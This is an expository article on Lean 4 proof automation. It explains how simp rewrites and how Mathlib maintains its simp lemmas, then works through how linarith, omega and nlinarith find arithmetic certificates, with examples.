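Comparing expressions by size before rewriting them owes much to a method that Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix published in 1970. Knuth-Bendix completion tries to turn a list of equations into one-way rules that give the same final result whichever rule is applied first, a property called confluence. It needs an order on expressions in which no chain can go down forever, and it uses that order to point each equation from its larger side to its smaller one. It then looks for an expression that two rules can rewrite differently and simplifies both results as far as possible. If they still differ, it adds the equation between them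 as a new rule. It repeats this until every such pair of results simplifies to the same expression.

Take three rules for groups:

```
x * 1        →  x
x * x⁻¹      →  1
x * (y * z)  →  (x * y) * z
```

Two of the three rules apply to b * (c * c⁻¹). The rule for inverses gives b * 1, which simplifies to b. Associativity gives (b * c) * c⁻¹, which none of the three can simplify. The two results must be equal, so completion adds the rule (b * c) * c⁻¹ → b. Completion ends with ten rules, a mirror image of the set that Knuth and Bendix obtained. To check whether two expressions are equal in every group, one can simplify both with the ten rules and compare the results.

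Completion sometimes runs forever. In its original form it also fails on commutativity, because neither side of x + y = y + x is larger for every x and y. Later researchers kept such equations but applied them only when the result was smaller, as simp does.

Simp borrows only this last part. In *Is `simp` still an ordered rewriting system in Lean 4?*, Henrik Böving points out to Voss (2025) that, except in the special case of rearranged variables, simp rewrites from left to right with no protection against loops and no guarantee of confluence. It also doesn't run completion, so people have to supply the missing rules. For example, Mathlib includes (b * c) * c⁻¹ = b as the simp lemma `mul_inv_cancel_right`.

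### Where simp fails

Ordinary rules can easily form a loop. In Böving's example, one simp lemma rewrites f(x) to g(x) and another rewrites g(x) to f(x). Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they make simp fail with a maximum recursion depth error. In *Detecting which lemmas make simp loop*, Dillies (2024) showed a similar pair and asked for the error message to name the lemmas responsible. Lean has a check that logs a warning if a given theorem loops with the current rules.

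The fixed order can also block rewrites that a user wants. In *lean4#1743*, Morrison (2022) wanted simp to apply some conditional lemmas even when the order would reject the result. Morrison could think only of "dreadful hacks", such as giving the lemmas superfluous parameters so that simp would not recognise them as rearrangements.

Sometimes the needed fact is available but points the wrong way. If a hypothesis h says 0 = m, then `simp [h]` uses it to replace 0 with m, when the user probably wants to replace m with 0. Writing `simp [← h]` reverses it. A harder case is a proof that has to make an expression more complicated before it gets simpler. Suppose that b * a = 1 and a * c = 1 in a group. The usual proof that b = c is

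b = b * 1 = b * (a * c) = (b * a) * c = 1 * c = c.

The proof starts by replacing b with b * 1, but simp has a rule that rewrites b * 1 to b. The goal b = c contains no product, so simp can't use the two hypotheses to rewrite it and makes no progress even when given both.

### How a person simplifies

The Lean community's guide asks how a human would prove that a * a⁻¹ * 1 * b = b * c * c⁻¹ in a group. Its answer is that they would notice that a * a⁻¹ = 1, then that 1 * 1 = 1, and so on until they reached b = b, and that simp does the same. Lean's record of the rewrites supports this as far as the individual steps go:

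```
a * a⁻¹      ==>  1
1 * 1        ==>  1
1 * b        ==>  b
b * c * c⁻¹  ==>  b
b = b        ==>  True
```

In the fourth line, Lean parses b * c * c⁻¹ as (b * c) * c⁻¹, so c * c⁻¹ is not a subexpression and the rule for inverses doesn't apply. A person would ignore the brackets and cancel, but simp gets the same result only because someone added `mul_inv_cancel_right` to the library.

People also simplify with a goal in mind. They look at both sides of an equation at once and stop when the two agree. Simp works on each side without reference to the other, so even when both sides are the same complicated expression, it normally simplifies that expression before it applies the rule a = a. To verify that a * b * c * d * e = c * (b * e * a) * d, most people would check that the same five factors appear on each side. Simp instead sorts both products into the same order, which a person would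 have no other reason to use. A tutorial by Lovett Software recommends simp for problems like this, which it calls "very boring for a human".

Above all, a person can change the direction of rewriting, expanding a product in one line and factoring the result in the next. A user can get the same effect by calling simp twice with different lemmas. The person or trained prover writing the calls then has to choose the lemmas and their directions.

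## How the simp set is chosen and maintained

Mathlib's contributors build the simp set one lemma at a time, by tagging theorems `@[simp]`. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis, 2020) reports over 7,000 simp lemmas among about 42,000 definitions and theorems. The earlier figure of more than ten thousand comes from the Lean community's undated simp guide. The current number is probably much higher, since the library grew from about 170,000 lines of code in 2020 to 1.9 million in 2025 (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, *Growing Mathlib*, 2025).

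### Simp normal forms

Simp does not generally treat n ≠ 0, 0 < n and 1 ≤ n as the same fact, so Mathlib's contributors agree on one form, here 0 < n, and use it when they write lemmas. They often add simp lemmas that turn the other forms into it. An expression is in simp normal form when no rule in the simp set can change it.

Some of these conventions are choices between symbols. Mathlib prefers < to >, for example. Lean defines a > b as b < a, so the two mean the same thing, but simp matches the symbol as written. Using a single symbol means contributors only have to state each fact about order once. By 2020 Mathlib had a linter, a program that checks code for likely mistakes, to flag any theorem whose statement used > or ≥.

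Mathlib uses `s.Nonempty` rather than s ≠ ∅ to express that a set s has at least one element. Both are correct, but `s.Nonempty` directly asserts that an element exists, and the next step of a proof often needs such an element.

Lean also has separate types for finite sets and for sets in general, and it can convert the first into the second. If s is a finite set, a user can therefore write "a is in s" with or without the conversion. Mathlib prefers the version without it, and the simp lemma `mem_coe` removes the conversion so that lemmas about membership in finite sets apply.

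Sometimes a simp convention affects a whole theory. The p-adic numbers are a number system in which a prime p determines the size of each number. Mathlib has a special function for this size, as well as the general norm notation ‖q‖ for the size of vectors, functions and much else. According to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019), simp replaces the special function with the general notation, and contributors state further p-adic facts, such as ‖q * r‖ = ‖q‖ * ‖r‖, in that notation. They can then use general results about norms for p-adic numbers too.

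Contributors need to use the same normal forms, even if a mathematician could reasonably prefer others, because simp may miss a simplification if two lemmas express the same concept differently. *Simp Normal Forms*, in The Lean Language Reference, therefore treats the simp set as part of a library's interface, as much as the types of its definitions.

### When to tag a lemma

The right-hand side of a simp lemma should be simpler than the left. It should also already be in simp normal form, which helps ensure that simp eventually stops.

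The left-hand side of a simp lemma should already be simplified. Simp will never apply the lemma f(0 + x) = g(x), for example, because it works from the inside out. It replaces 0 + x with x before it reaches f, so the pattern f(0 + x) no longer matches anything. Stating the lemma as f(x) = g(x) fixes this.

When several lemmas match, simp chooses between them by priority, which is normally 1,000. Lean gives the defining equations of functions a priority of 100 or less, so simp tries them late. When priorities are equal, simp tries the most recent lemma first, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Simp sets*. This can prevent an older lemma from ever being used. Suppose one lemma gives the length of a one-element list [x] as 1, and a later one gives the length of x :: l as the length of l plus 1. Lean reads [x] as x :: [], so the later lemma also matches [x] and simp never reaches the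 earlier one.

New definitions usually need simp lemmas of their own. Mathlib's basic file on complex numbers has almost 100, including the rule from the previous section for the real part of a sum. Lean can generate some of the routine ones automatically. If a user tags the definition of an object with several components with `@[simps]`, Lean generates a simp lemma for the value of each component.

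The Lean Language Reference recommends that every rule a library adds to the default simp set mention at least one of that library's own definitions. Otherwise, importing the library could change how simp behaves on another library's definitions. Rules that don't meet this condition can go in a separate simp set, which users have to request by name.

### The simpNF linter

People often cannot tell by looking whether a left-hand side is in normal form, since this depends on every other lemma in the simp set. Mathlib therefore uses a linter called simpNF, which runs simp on the left-hand side of each simp lemma and examines the resulting proof. If the proof uses the lemma itself, the lemma passes. A lemma also passes if its left-hand side does not simplify at all, which commonly happens when the lemma has a condition that simp cannot prove. Otherwise, another rule has changed the left-hand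 side first, and the linter prints a warning listing the lemmas responsible.

The first version checked only whether the arguments on the left-hand side were in normal form, but van Doorn and colleagues report that it still found more than a hundred faulty lemmas across Mathlib. Some of them had been fine in the file where they were written, but a simp lemma in a later file had made them useless, so their authors could not have noticed the problem when writing them.

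The linter had faults too, and for a time it ignored errors from failing tactics. Mathlib's *fix(tactic/lint): simp_nf* repaired this, and the message attached to the change lists what the corrected linter found. Lean was sometimes discarding simp lemmas altogether, and some types had badly defined conversions that made simp alternate forever between two ways of writing the same function application.

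The linter now belongs to Batteries, a community extension of Lean's standard library. Batteries' *Linter for simplification lemmas* lists two related checks. One finds lemmas whose left-hand side begins with a variable, such as the rule that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for every homomorphism f, which simp cannot use in that form. The other flags commutativity laws. Ordered rewriting keeps simp from looping on them, but van Doorn and colleagues found the results unpredictable in nested expressions. Users who want to sort the terms of a sum therefore name the laws explicitly when they call simp.

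### Lemmas that simp tries in vain

A lemma can pass these checks and still do more harm than good. In *Infrastructure for tracking frequently applied simp theorems*, Ballard (2024) used a modified version of Lean to count how often simp tried each lemma during the compilation of Mathlib, and how often the lemma worked. The rule that composition is associative in category theory worked in all but one of 11,555 attempts. A lemma about equations between numerals failed in all 46,478 attempts, because simp's index recorded only that its left-hand side was an equation, so simp tried the lemma on every kind of equation.

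A lemma about ordinals ranked second among the lemmas that never worked, with 22,829 attempts. Its author, Violeta Hernández, replied that it "should absolutely not have been a simp lemma" and proposed a fix. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, later turned off some of the other worst cases.

The counts are not enough to decide whether a lemma should be tagged. Yury Kudryashov pointed out that some of the lemmas that failed were multiplicative versions of useful lemmas about addition, and that removing only one of each pair from the simp set would make the library less predictable. A lemma that never helps inside Mathlib may also help in a project built on it. Tomas Skrivan blamed many of the wasted attempts on the index, which handles statements of the form "for all x" poorly. Improving the index would reduce wasted attempts without removing any lemmas from the simp set.

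### Confluence

Two good lemmas can also conflict. Suppose that the simp set contains the rules f(g x) = a, for every x, and g b = c. The expression f(g b) can then change in two ways:

```
f(g b)  →  a        by the first rule
f(g b)  →  f c      by the second rule
```

Suppose a simp set contains the rules f(g x) = a and g b = c. If no other rule applies to a or to f c, the result of simplifying f(g b) depends on which rule simp uses first, so the simp set is not confluent. Simp works from the inside out, so it rewrites f(g b) to f c. It then fails to prove f(g b) = a, even though this is the first rule with x = b. The simpNF linter does not flag this, because g x cannot be simplified when x is a variable. Knuth-Bendix completion would resolve the conflict by adding the rule f c = a.

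Gerbscheid (2024), in *nonconfluent simp `Fin.succ_zero_eq_one`*, reported a real example. Lean has a function that returns one value for 0 and another for the successor of any number, and a simp lemma evaluates it on successors. Gerbscheid set these values to False and True and applied the function to the successor of 0, so the result should have been True. But simp first replaced "the successor of 0" with 1, so the lemma no longer matched and simp got stuck. Morrison replied that Mathlib would need extra copies of the lemma for particular numbers such as 1. The alternative was to remove the rule that produces the 1. Morrison tried this after adding some new simprocs, and only two proofs in Mathlib failed, but Morrison was still unsure whether it was a good idea.

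Lean does not guarantee that a simp set is confluent, but its documentation encourages library authors to aim for confluence because conflicts often reveal missing or badly chosen lemmas. Van Doorn and colleagues planned a linter that would list conflicts and let people decide how to name, direct and generalise the missing equations. They mention that Kaliszyk and Sternagel had already used completion to derive a simp set automatically for HOL Light's standard library.

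Morrison later worked with a confluence checker for Lean, which, like completion, looks for expressions that two rules rewrite differently. In December 2024 the checker was still not part of Lean, and Morrison explained that "we keep accumulating non-confluence problems faster than I fix them". It also seemed to have missed Gerbscheid's example. In April 2025, Lean developer Joachim Breitner said that the checker was on a separate branch and that Morrison was using it heavily to improve the rules for Lean's basic types.

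Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, wanted the simp set to stay confluent as it grows, so that a goal simp can prove today will remain provable after someone adds another lemma. He asked Morrison whether simp should be confluent and reported being told that this was "asking too much in practice".

### Disputed tags

Buzzard's exchange with Morrison came from a discussion that began with one failed proof. In *simp doesn't work until I remove certain theorem*, Wang (2025) wanted to prove that (s/t)ᵗ equals the product of t copies of s/t. Plain `simp` failed, but `simp only` with two lemmas succeeded. The default simp set had an additional rule that splits a product of fractions into a fraction of products:

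```
with the two lemmas:    product of t copies of s/t  →  (s/t)ᵗ
with the default set:   product of t copies of s/t
                          →  (product of t copies of s) / (product of t copies of t)
                          →  sᵗ / tᵗ
```

Having more lemmas made simp weaker on this goal, because the other side of the equation was still (s/t)ᵗ and simp had no rule to turn it into sᵗ / tᵗ.

Contributors disagreed about the remedy. Ruben Van de Velde thought the splitting rule should probably lose its simp tag. Yaël Dillies, who had apparently added it, agreed that it was a bad simp lemma, but for a different reason. The product's index set appears once on the left and twice on the right, so a complicated set would make the expression much longer. Buzzard said the corresponding rule for sums and differences looked fine to him. Bolton Bailey disagreed, asking what would happen to a user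 who had a hypothesis h = f − g and wanted to keep the difference together. The group could instead have restored confluence by tagging the law (a/b)ⁿ = aⁿ/bⁿ, but Wang could not tell which side of it was simpler.

Another participant, Sabbir Rahman, raised the rule that replaces the pair (0, 0) with 0. He wanted to prove that the set {(0, 0), (0, 1)} has two elements, but after simp rewrote the first pair, it could no longer detect that the pairs differed in their second component. Buzzard tested one argument for the rule, that it should help simplify (0, 0) + (x, y) using 0 + z = z, and found that simp could do this without the rule by comparing the components separately. He suggested removing the rule's simp tag to see whether Mathlib broke or became slower, and Wang submitted a change to remove it.

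Experience has settled some other cases. In 2017 Lean had a simp lemma that rewrote a − b as a + (−b), and Buzzard recalls that it "drove everyone nuts". Mathematicians use this identity, and it reduces two operations to one, but as a default it also changed the subtractions that users wanted to keep.

### Simp in the middle of a proof

Because the simp set keeps changing, maintainers discourage a bare `simp` that leaves something still to prove. Suppose that a proof contains these two lines:

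```lean
  simp
  rw [foo_eq_bar]
```

Suppose the first line of a proof simplifies the goal with `simp`, and the second rewrites `foo` to `bar`. Later, someone elsewhere in the library tags `foo_eq_bar` as a simp lemma. The first line now makes that rewrite too, so the second fails because there is no `foo` left to rewrite. To repair the proof, a maintainer has to work out what the goal used to look like between the two lines. If `simp` is the last step, a later failure is easier to fix because the goal it was meant to prove is clear.

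Users can avoid the problem by writing `simp?`, which runs `simp` and suggests a `simp only` call listing the lemmas it used. New tags do not affect that list. Users can also state the intermediate goal explicitly, so that `simp` has a fixed target. Mathlib's flexible linter warns when a rigid tactic, such as `rw`, works on something that a flexible tactic, such as `simp`, has changed. Flexible tactics accept many goals and can leave varied results. According to Mathlib's *The "flexible" linter*, `simp only` does not count as flexible.

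At the end of a proof, plain `simp` is usually easier to maintain than a list of lemmas, because it picks up changes to the simp set automatically, while the list may need editing by hand.

However, `simp only` fixes the list of lemmas but not the order in which simp tries them. Breitner (2024), in *simp proofs depend on order in which lemmas are tried*, tested a version of Lean that tried specific lemmas before general ones, and many proofs broke, including some that used `simp only`. A few had worked largely by accident. One gave simp a rule about remainders that can loop forever, and succeeded only because simp happened to apply other rules at the right moments. Breitner suggested having Lean shuffle the order of equal-priority lemmas during testing to expose such proofs, but doubted whether this would be worthwhile.

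### The collection and the engine

Breitner's experiment kept the lemmas but changed the order in which the engine, the program that applies them, tries equal candidates. At the time of his report, he had edited 14 files, 1,163 files compiled, and about 3,300 were still to go. The order therefore mattered to only a small share of the files tested. This is limited evidence, because those files covered basic material and the order is only one part of the engine.

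Removing the lemmas weakens `simp` far more. `simp only` with an empty list runs the same engine but can do little beyond computing with definitions and recognising that both sides of an equation are the same. It cannot prove the group identity at the end of the previous section, which plain `simp` needed four tagged lemmas to prove. Most of the mathematics in a typical `simp` proof comes from the simp set.

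How large a simp set is practical depends on how simp is implemented. Lean 3 indexed lemmas only by the first constant in their pattern, and contributors often gave simp a short list of lemmas to save time. Baanen and colleagues report that Lean 4's more detailed index has made such lists much less necessary. Even so, Lean spends about 14% of its time running simp when it compiles Mathlib, twice as much as on all other tactics combined.

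A trained prover that writes `simp` relies on both the simp set and the simplification engine, so its success can depend on the installed version of Mathlib. On Wang's problem, plain `simp` failed because of one tag. A prover that then succeeded by naming the right two lemmas would be supplying some of the strategy itself, unless it had copied the choice from a human proof.

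## How omega, linarith and nlinarith prove arithmetic facts

Most of simp's power comes from the thousands of lemmas that people have tagged for it. The arithmetic tactics don't need such a collection, because each runs a general algorithm for a class of problems. Linarith handles linear inequalities in ordered number systems such as the rationals and the reals. A linear expression can add variables and multiply them by constants, but not by each other. Omega handles linear equations and inequalities about integers and natural numbers. Nlinarith extends linarith to some problems that contain products of variables.

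### Adding inequalities to reach a contradiction

Suppose that 2x + y ≤ 4, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 3. No numbers satisfy all three conditions, and the proof is short. Move everything to the left-hand side, multiply the second inequality by 2, and add:

```
2x + y - 4  ≤ 0      times 1
1 - x       ≤ 0      times 2
3 - y       ≤ 0      times 1
----------------
1           ≤ 0
```

The variables cancel and leave a false statement. The multipliers 1, 2 and 1 form a certificate, so anyone can use them to confirm the contradiction with a little algebra, without knowing how they were found. Multipliers for inequalities can't be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, but multipliers for equations can have either sign.

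A finite list of linear inequalities has no solution in the rationals or the reals exactly when such a certificate exists, that is, when the inequalities can be scaled by non-negative multipliers and added to give a contradiction such as 1 ≤ 0 or 0 < 0. This is Farkas' lemma, in the version that also covers strict inequalities. A program that searches thoroughly for multipliers will therefore find them whenever the list has no solution in the rationals or the reals.

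When the goal is itself an inequality, linarith adds its opposite to the hypotheses, as in the first section. Rocq's manual works through an example for lra, the corresponding tactic in that system. The hypotheses are x + 2y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 4, and the goal is x + y < 3. The opposite of the goal is x + y ≥ 3, and the multipliers 1, 1 and 3 give

(x + 2y − 4) + (2x + y − 4) + 3(3 − x − y) = 1,

so once again 1 ≤ 0. A person would more likely add the two hypotheses to get 3(x + y) ≤ 8, then divide by 3. The two arguments use the same arithmetic, though one of them runs forwards and the other ends in a contradiction.

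### Preparing the problem

Few goals have this form, so linarith rewrites them first. It turns inequalities about natural numbers into inequalities about integers, and it multiplies through to remove division by constants. If the goal is an equation, linarith proves the ≤ and ≥ inequalities separately. If the hypotheses concern several number systems, it treats each system as a separate problem, and a contradiction in any one of them is enough.

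Linarith does not normally use hypotheses of the form x ≠ y. Such a hypothesis means that either x < y or x > y, so using it would require a proof for each case, and ten of them would produce 1,024 combinations. Mathlib therefore makes this splitting an option that users have to switch on.

linarith treats any term it cannot break down as an unknown, called an atom. This is why it could do little with |x| in the first section. It also fails to prove id x ≥ x, even though the function id returns its argument unchanged, because it treats id x and x as different atoms. `linarith!` can prove this because it unfolds more definitions when comparing atoms, but doing so can be slow.

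### Finding the multipliers

Mathlib provides two ways to search for a certificate. The older one is Fourier-Motzkin elimination, which removes one variable at a time by combining each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds. In the first example, x has the lower bound x ≥ 1 and the upper bound 2x ≤ 4 − y. Doubling the lower bound gives 2 ≤ 2x, so 2 ≤ 4 − y, or y ≤ 2. Only y is left, and its bounds y ≤ 2 and y ≥ 3 contradict each other.

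The program also records where each new inequality came from. It obtained y ≤ 2 from one copy of the first hypothesis and two copies of the second, then added one copy of the third to reach the contradiction, so the multipliers are 1, 2 and 1. The method is sometimes faster on small problems, but according to Mathlib's documentation the implementation has bugs and cannot handle large ones.

The default search skips the variables and solves for the multipliers directly. Linarith adds the fact −1 < 0 to the list, so that a successful sum always comes to exactly 0 < 0. Call the four multipliers v₁ to v₄, with v₄ for the added fact. The coefficients of x, the coefficients of y and the constants must each cancel:

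```
x:           2v₁ -  v₂               = 0
y:            v₁        -  v₃        = 0
constants:  -4v₁ +  v₂  + 3v₃  -  v₄ = 0
```

The task, in the notation of Mathlib's page on this search, is to find a vector v of nonnegative multipliers such that Av = 0, where A is the matrix of coefficients. At least one strict inequality must also have a positive multiplier, since non-strict inequalities alone would only add up to 0 ≤ 0, which is not a contradiction.

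Linarith first solves the equations by Gaussian elimination. Here that gives v₂ = 2v₁, v₃ = v₁ and v₄ = v₁, so choosing v₁ = 1 completes the certificate. Larger problems have more hypotheses than they need, which leaves several multipliers free, and choosing these carelessly could make another multiplier negative. Finding values that avoid this is a linear programming problem, which linarith solves with the simplex algorithm. The permitted values form a region with flat sides, and the algorithm moves from corner to corner, looking for one where a strict inequality has a positive multiplier. Bland's rule for choosing the next move stops it from looping forever.

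Linarith checks the multipliers that the simplex program proposes. It multiplies the hypotheses by them and calls `ring`, a tactic that proves algebraic identities by putting both sides into a standard form, to confirm that the left-hand sides add up to zero. The hypotheses imply that the same sum is less than zero, and linarith builds a proof of this contradiction for the kernel. A bug in the simplex program can at worst make linarith fail. Users can also supply their own search program, which only has to return a list of multipliers.

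### An equation that separates linarith from omega

Consider 4x + 6y = 7. It has rational solutions, such as x = 7/4 and y = 0, but it has no integer solutions, because 4x + 6y is even whenever x and y are integers. This line therefore proves a true statement:

```lean
example (x y : ℤ) (h : 4 * x + 6 * y = 7) : False := by
  omega
```

Linarith fails on the same goal. Any certificate it found would also hold for rational numbers, so the rational solution means that no certificate exists. According to Mathlib's documentation, linarith proves every contradiction among linear inequalities over the rationals but only some over the integers, for which it has a little special handling.

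Omega proves that 4x + 6y = 7 has no integer solutions by dividing by common factors. The greatest common divisor of 4 and 6 is 2, which does not divide 7. A person would probably make the same argument by saying that the left side is even and 7 is odd.

For inequalities, omega divides and then rounds. If 4x + 6y ≤ 7, then 2x + 3y ≤ 3.5, and since the left-hand side is an integer, 2x + 3y ≤ 3. The rounded inequality excludes some rational solutions but no integer ones. If 4x + 6y ≥ 7, the same reasoning gives 2x + 3y ≥ 4. The equation 4x + 6y = 7 implies both rounded inequalities, and linarith could find the contradiction between them. omega does not work on the reals, where this rounding would be wrong.

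### From compilers to proofs

*The Omega Test* (Pugh, 1992) introduced the method behind omega for use in compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler can speed up a loop by reordering its steps, but only if no step needs a value that another step writes. In Pugh's example, a variable i runs from 1 to 100 and, for each i, a variable j runs from i to 100. Each step copies the table entry in row 100, column j into row i, column j + 1.

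Suppose one step writes to a location and another reads from it. If i and j are the loop variables in the first step, and k is the value of j in the second, the two locations are the same only if i = 100 and j + 1 = k. The loop requires i ≤ j ≤ 100, so j = 100 and k = 101. But k cannot exceed 100 either, so no location is both read and written.

Pugh reported that solving integer problems exactly in a compiler took an average of less than 500 microseconds per pair of array references for almost all programs, on a workstation of the time, although the worst cases take exponentially longer. Many people had thought that exact solving was too slow for a compiler.

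Lean's version starts with ordinary goals about numbers, so it needs more preparation. According to the documentation in its source code, omega assumes the opposite of the goal and turns facts about natural numbers into facts about integers. It replaces x > y with x ≥ y + 1, which is valid only for whole numbers. For x / 3, which Lean rounds down, omega introduces a new integer α for the quotient and adds the constraint 0 ≤ x − 3α ≤ 2. It replaces the remainder of x on division by 3 with x − 3α and treats "3 divides x" as the claim that this remainder is zero.

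Subtraction of natural numbers needs more care. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 2 − 5 as 0. The claim that (a − b) + b ≥ a for all natural numbers a and b therefore has two cases. If b ≤ a, the left-hand side equals a. If a < b, the subtraction gives 0 and the left-hand side is b, which is larger than a. Omega records both possibilities but first looks for a contradiction without using either, and splits the proof into cases only if that fails. It takes pending splits in the order they arose.

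### Removing equations

Omega next uses each equation to eliminate a variable. If some variable has coefficient 1 or −1, omega solves for that variable and substitutes the result everywhere else, as students learn to do in school.

If every coefficient is larger, solving would introduce fractions. Suppose that 3x + 5y = 7 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 3. Omega takes the smallest coefficient, 3, and adds 1 to get 4. It then writes the equation as 3x + 5y − 7 = 0 and replaces each number with its remainder on division by 4, using remainders close to zero, so that 3 becomes −1, 5 becomes 1 and −7 becomes 1. Since each number changed by a multiple of 4, the new expression −x + y + 1 must also be a multiple of 4. Call it 4α. Now x has coefficient −1, and omega can solve for it:

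x = y + 1 − 4α.

Substituting this into the original equation and dividing by 4 gives 2y − 3α = 1. Omega has replaced x with another variable, α, but the coefficients are smaller. The same trick with remainders on division by 3 gives y = −3β − 1, and then α = −2β − 1, with no fractions. Working back,

x = 5β + 4 and y = −3β − 1.

These formulas give every integer solution as β runs through the integers. The condition 0 ≤ x ≤ 3 becomes −4 ≤ 5β ≤ −1. Dividing by 5, then rounding the lower bound up and the upper bound down, gives 0 ≤ β ≤ −1. This is impossible, so the original equation has no integer solution with x between 0 and 3.

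Pugh proves that the coefficients keep shrinking until one of them is 1 or −1. Lean's programmers rely on that fact but did not have to prove it in Lean. According to Lean's page on the core of the algorithm, omega stores only a short justification for each new fact until it finds a contradiction, and then builds the formal proof.

### Shadows

Once only inequalities remain, omega removes variables from them by Fourier-Motzkin elimination. Over the integers, the resulting inequalities can allow values that the original ones rule out. Suppose y ≤ 2x and 3x ≤ z. Tripling the first inequality and doubling the second gives 3y ≤ 6x ≤ 2z, so elimination replaces the two inequalities with 3y ≤ 2z. The values y = 1 and z = 2 satisfy this inequality, but x would then have to lie between 1/2 and 2/3, and no integer does.

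Elimination is exact if the lower bound is y ≤ x instead. It gives 3y ≤ z, and whenever this holds, x = y satisfies both original inequalities. In general, an elimination is exact if the variable has coefficient 1 in all its lower bounds or in all its upper bounds. Omega therefore looks first for a variable whose removal adds no new inequalities, then for an exact elimination, and breaks ties by the number of inequalities added.

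Pugh explains the inexact case by picturing the solutions of the inequalities as a solid object. Eliminating a variable produces the object's shadow, called the real shadow, in one dimension fewer. If the real shadow contains no integer point, neither does the object. However, a thin object can cast a shadow over an integer point without containing one. Pugh therefore imagines the object as translucent, so that its thicker parts cast a darker shadow, and defines the dark shadow so that every integer point in it lies below an integer point in the object.

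The definition follows from a short calculation. Suppose that p ≤ bx and ax ≤ q, where a and b are positive integers and p and q do not involve x. The real shadow is ap ≤ bq. If this holds but no integer x fits, both bounds on x lie strictly between two neighbouring integers, say i and i + 1. Then p is at least bi + 1 and q is at most a(i + 1) − 1, so bq − ap is at most ab − a − b. If the difference is any larger, an integer must fit. The dark shadow is therefore

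bq − ap ≥ (a − 1)(b − 1).

For the bounds y ≤ 2x and 3x ≤ z, the dark shadow requires 2z − 3y ≥ 2, which excludes y = 1 and z = 2. If either coefficient of x is 1, the right-hand side is 0 and the dark shadow coincides with the real shadow, so the elimination is exact.

An integer solution can still exist outside the dark shadow, but it must lie just above one of the lower bounds. The full Omega test checks each of the few possible distances from each lower bound as a separate problem, called a grey shadow. Each grey shadow adds an equation, so the procedure can return to eliminating equations.

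Pugh built an example, which he calls a nightmare, to need all of this:

```
 27 ≤ 11x + 13y ≤ 45
-10 ≤  7x -  9y ≤ 4
```

Eliminating x gives a real shadow in which y lies between about 0.76 and 2.24, so y could be 1 or 2. In the dark shadow, y lies between about 1.08 and 1.92, which contains no integer. The test must then try 16 grey shadows, six near one lower bound and ten near the other, none of which contains a solution. A person who saw the range of y would just try both values. If y = 1, the first line requires x = 2, but then 7x − 9y = 5, which is slightly too large. If y = 2, the first line requires x = 1, but then 7x − 9y = −11, which is slightly too small.

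Lean's omega implements normalisation, the elimination of equations and the real shadow, but not the dark or grey shadows. If the real shadow still has solutions, omega fails, so it cannot prove that Pugh's example has no integer solution. Rocq's older omega tactic and the one in Lean 3 had the same limitation. Rocq's *Micromega* presents Pugh's example as a goal on which Rocq's omega fails and its newer lia tactic succeeds.

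Lean's documentation describes failures from this cause as relatively rare, and Pugh found that compilers could almost always use exact eliminations. When Ezeh (2024) asked in *Tactic wishlist* about making omega complete, Kim Morrison advised against starting because the developers hoped to replace its implementation. The grind tactic now has an integer solver that is complete for linear integer arithmetic, according to Lean's *Linear Integer Arithmetic*.

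### Products and squares

Once two variables multiply each other, Farkas' lemma no longer guarantees a certificate. Nlinarith deals with this by adding facts to the problem and then running linarith. It adds two kinds:

- For every square a² or a * a that already appears in a hypothesis or the goal, it adds the fact that the square is at least 0.
- For every pair of inequalities or equations, it moves each to the form "0 ≤ something" (or the corresponding form with < or =) and adds the product of the two.

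Nlinarith first adds squares and products of pairs of hypotheses, including the negated goal and any hints. Linarith then treats each product of variables, such as xy or x², as a separate unknown. This method comes from Rocq's nra, which does the same before calling a linear tactic.

The products that nlinarith forms are often enough to prove the goal. Suppose that a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 1, and the goal is ab ≤ a. Nlinarith multiplies a ≥ 0 by 1 − b ≥ 0 on its own and gets a − ab ≥ 0, which is the goal rearranged.

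Nlinarith multiplies pairs of facts together, but it does not multiply the resulting products again. If x, y and z are all at least 0, it adds xy ≥ 0, xz ≥ 0 and yz ≥ 0, but it cannot prove xyz ≥ 0 because it never multiplies any of these by the remaining variable. If a user supplies xy ≥ 0 as a hint, nlinarith multiplies it by z ≥ 0 and finishes the proof. Multiplying only once keeps the problem small, since ten facts already have 45 pairs and every hint adds more.

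### A proof that needs a hint

For all real numbers x and y, x² + y² ≥ 2xy. The standard proof starts from the fact that (x − y)² is at least 0, and a user can pass this fact to nlinarith:

```lean
example (x y : ℝ) : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 ≥ 2 * x * y := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
```

The lemma `sq_nonneg` states that the square of any number is at least 0. Nlinarith assumes the opposite of the goal and expands the hint:

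```
opposite of the goal:   x² + y² - 2xy  < 0
hint:                 -(x² + y² - 2xy) ≤ 0
----------------------------------------
sum:                                0  < 0
```

Both multipliers are 1. The certificate uses none of the squares or products that nlinarith adds, so the hint contains the whole idea of the proof.

Without the hint, nlinarith fails. It adds x² ≥ 0 and y² ≥ 0 because those squares appear in the goal, but it does not add (x − y)² ≥ 0 because x − y does not appear there. Because linarith treats x², y² and xy as unrelated unknowns, the values x² = 1, y² = 1 and xy = 2 satisfy both added facts and the negated goal, even though no real x and y produce these values. The pairwise products also hold when x⁴ and y⁴ equal 1, x³y and xy³ equal 3/2, and x²y² equals 2. Since all these facts have a common solution in the unknowns, no certificate exists.

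The hint also has to be the right one. With (x + y)² ≥ 0, which is also true, nlinarith fails just as it does with no hint. This inequality expands to x² + 2xy + y² ≥ 0, and the same impossible values satisfy both it and every product that nlinarith forms with it.

### Which parts are human

A person can easily follow a linarith certificate, since adding multiples of inequalities is a standard textbook argument. But linarith searches for the certificate with the simplex algorithm, while a person with three inequalities looks for a combination that cancels, perhaps by trial and error. Omega's balanced remainders and shadows are even further from ordinary practice, although students do learn to solve for a variable with coefficient 1. Most of the design choices in these procedures, such as which variable to eliminate first, were meant to save computing time.

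The preparation is much closer to a mathematician's habits. People prove an equation between numbers by proving two inequalities, replace "greater than 3" with "at least 4" when they know a number is whole, and check separately what happens when a subtraction would go below zero. Anyone who has trained for mathematical competitions will also recognize nlinarith's additions, which are looking for squares and multiplying two inequalities together. Nlinarith's developers turned this advice into a fixed list and limited multiplication to one round.

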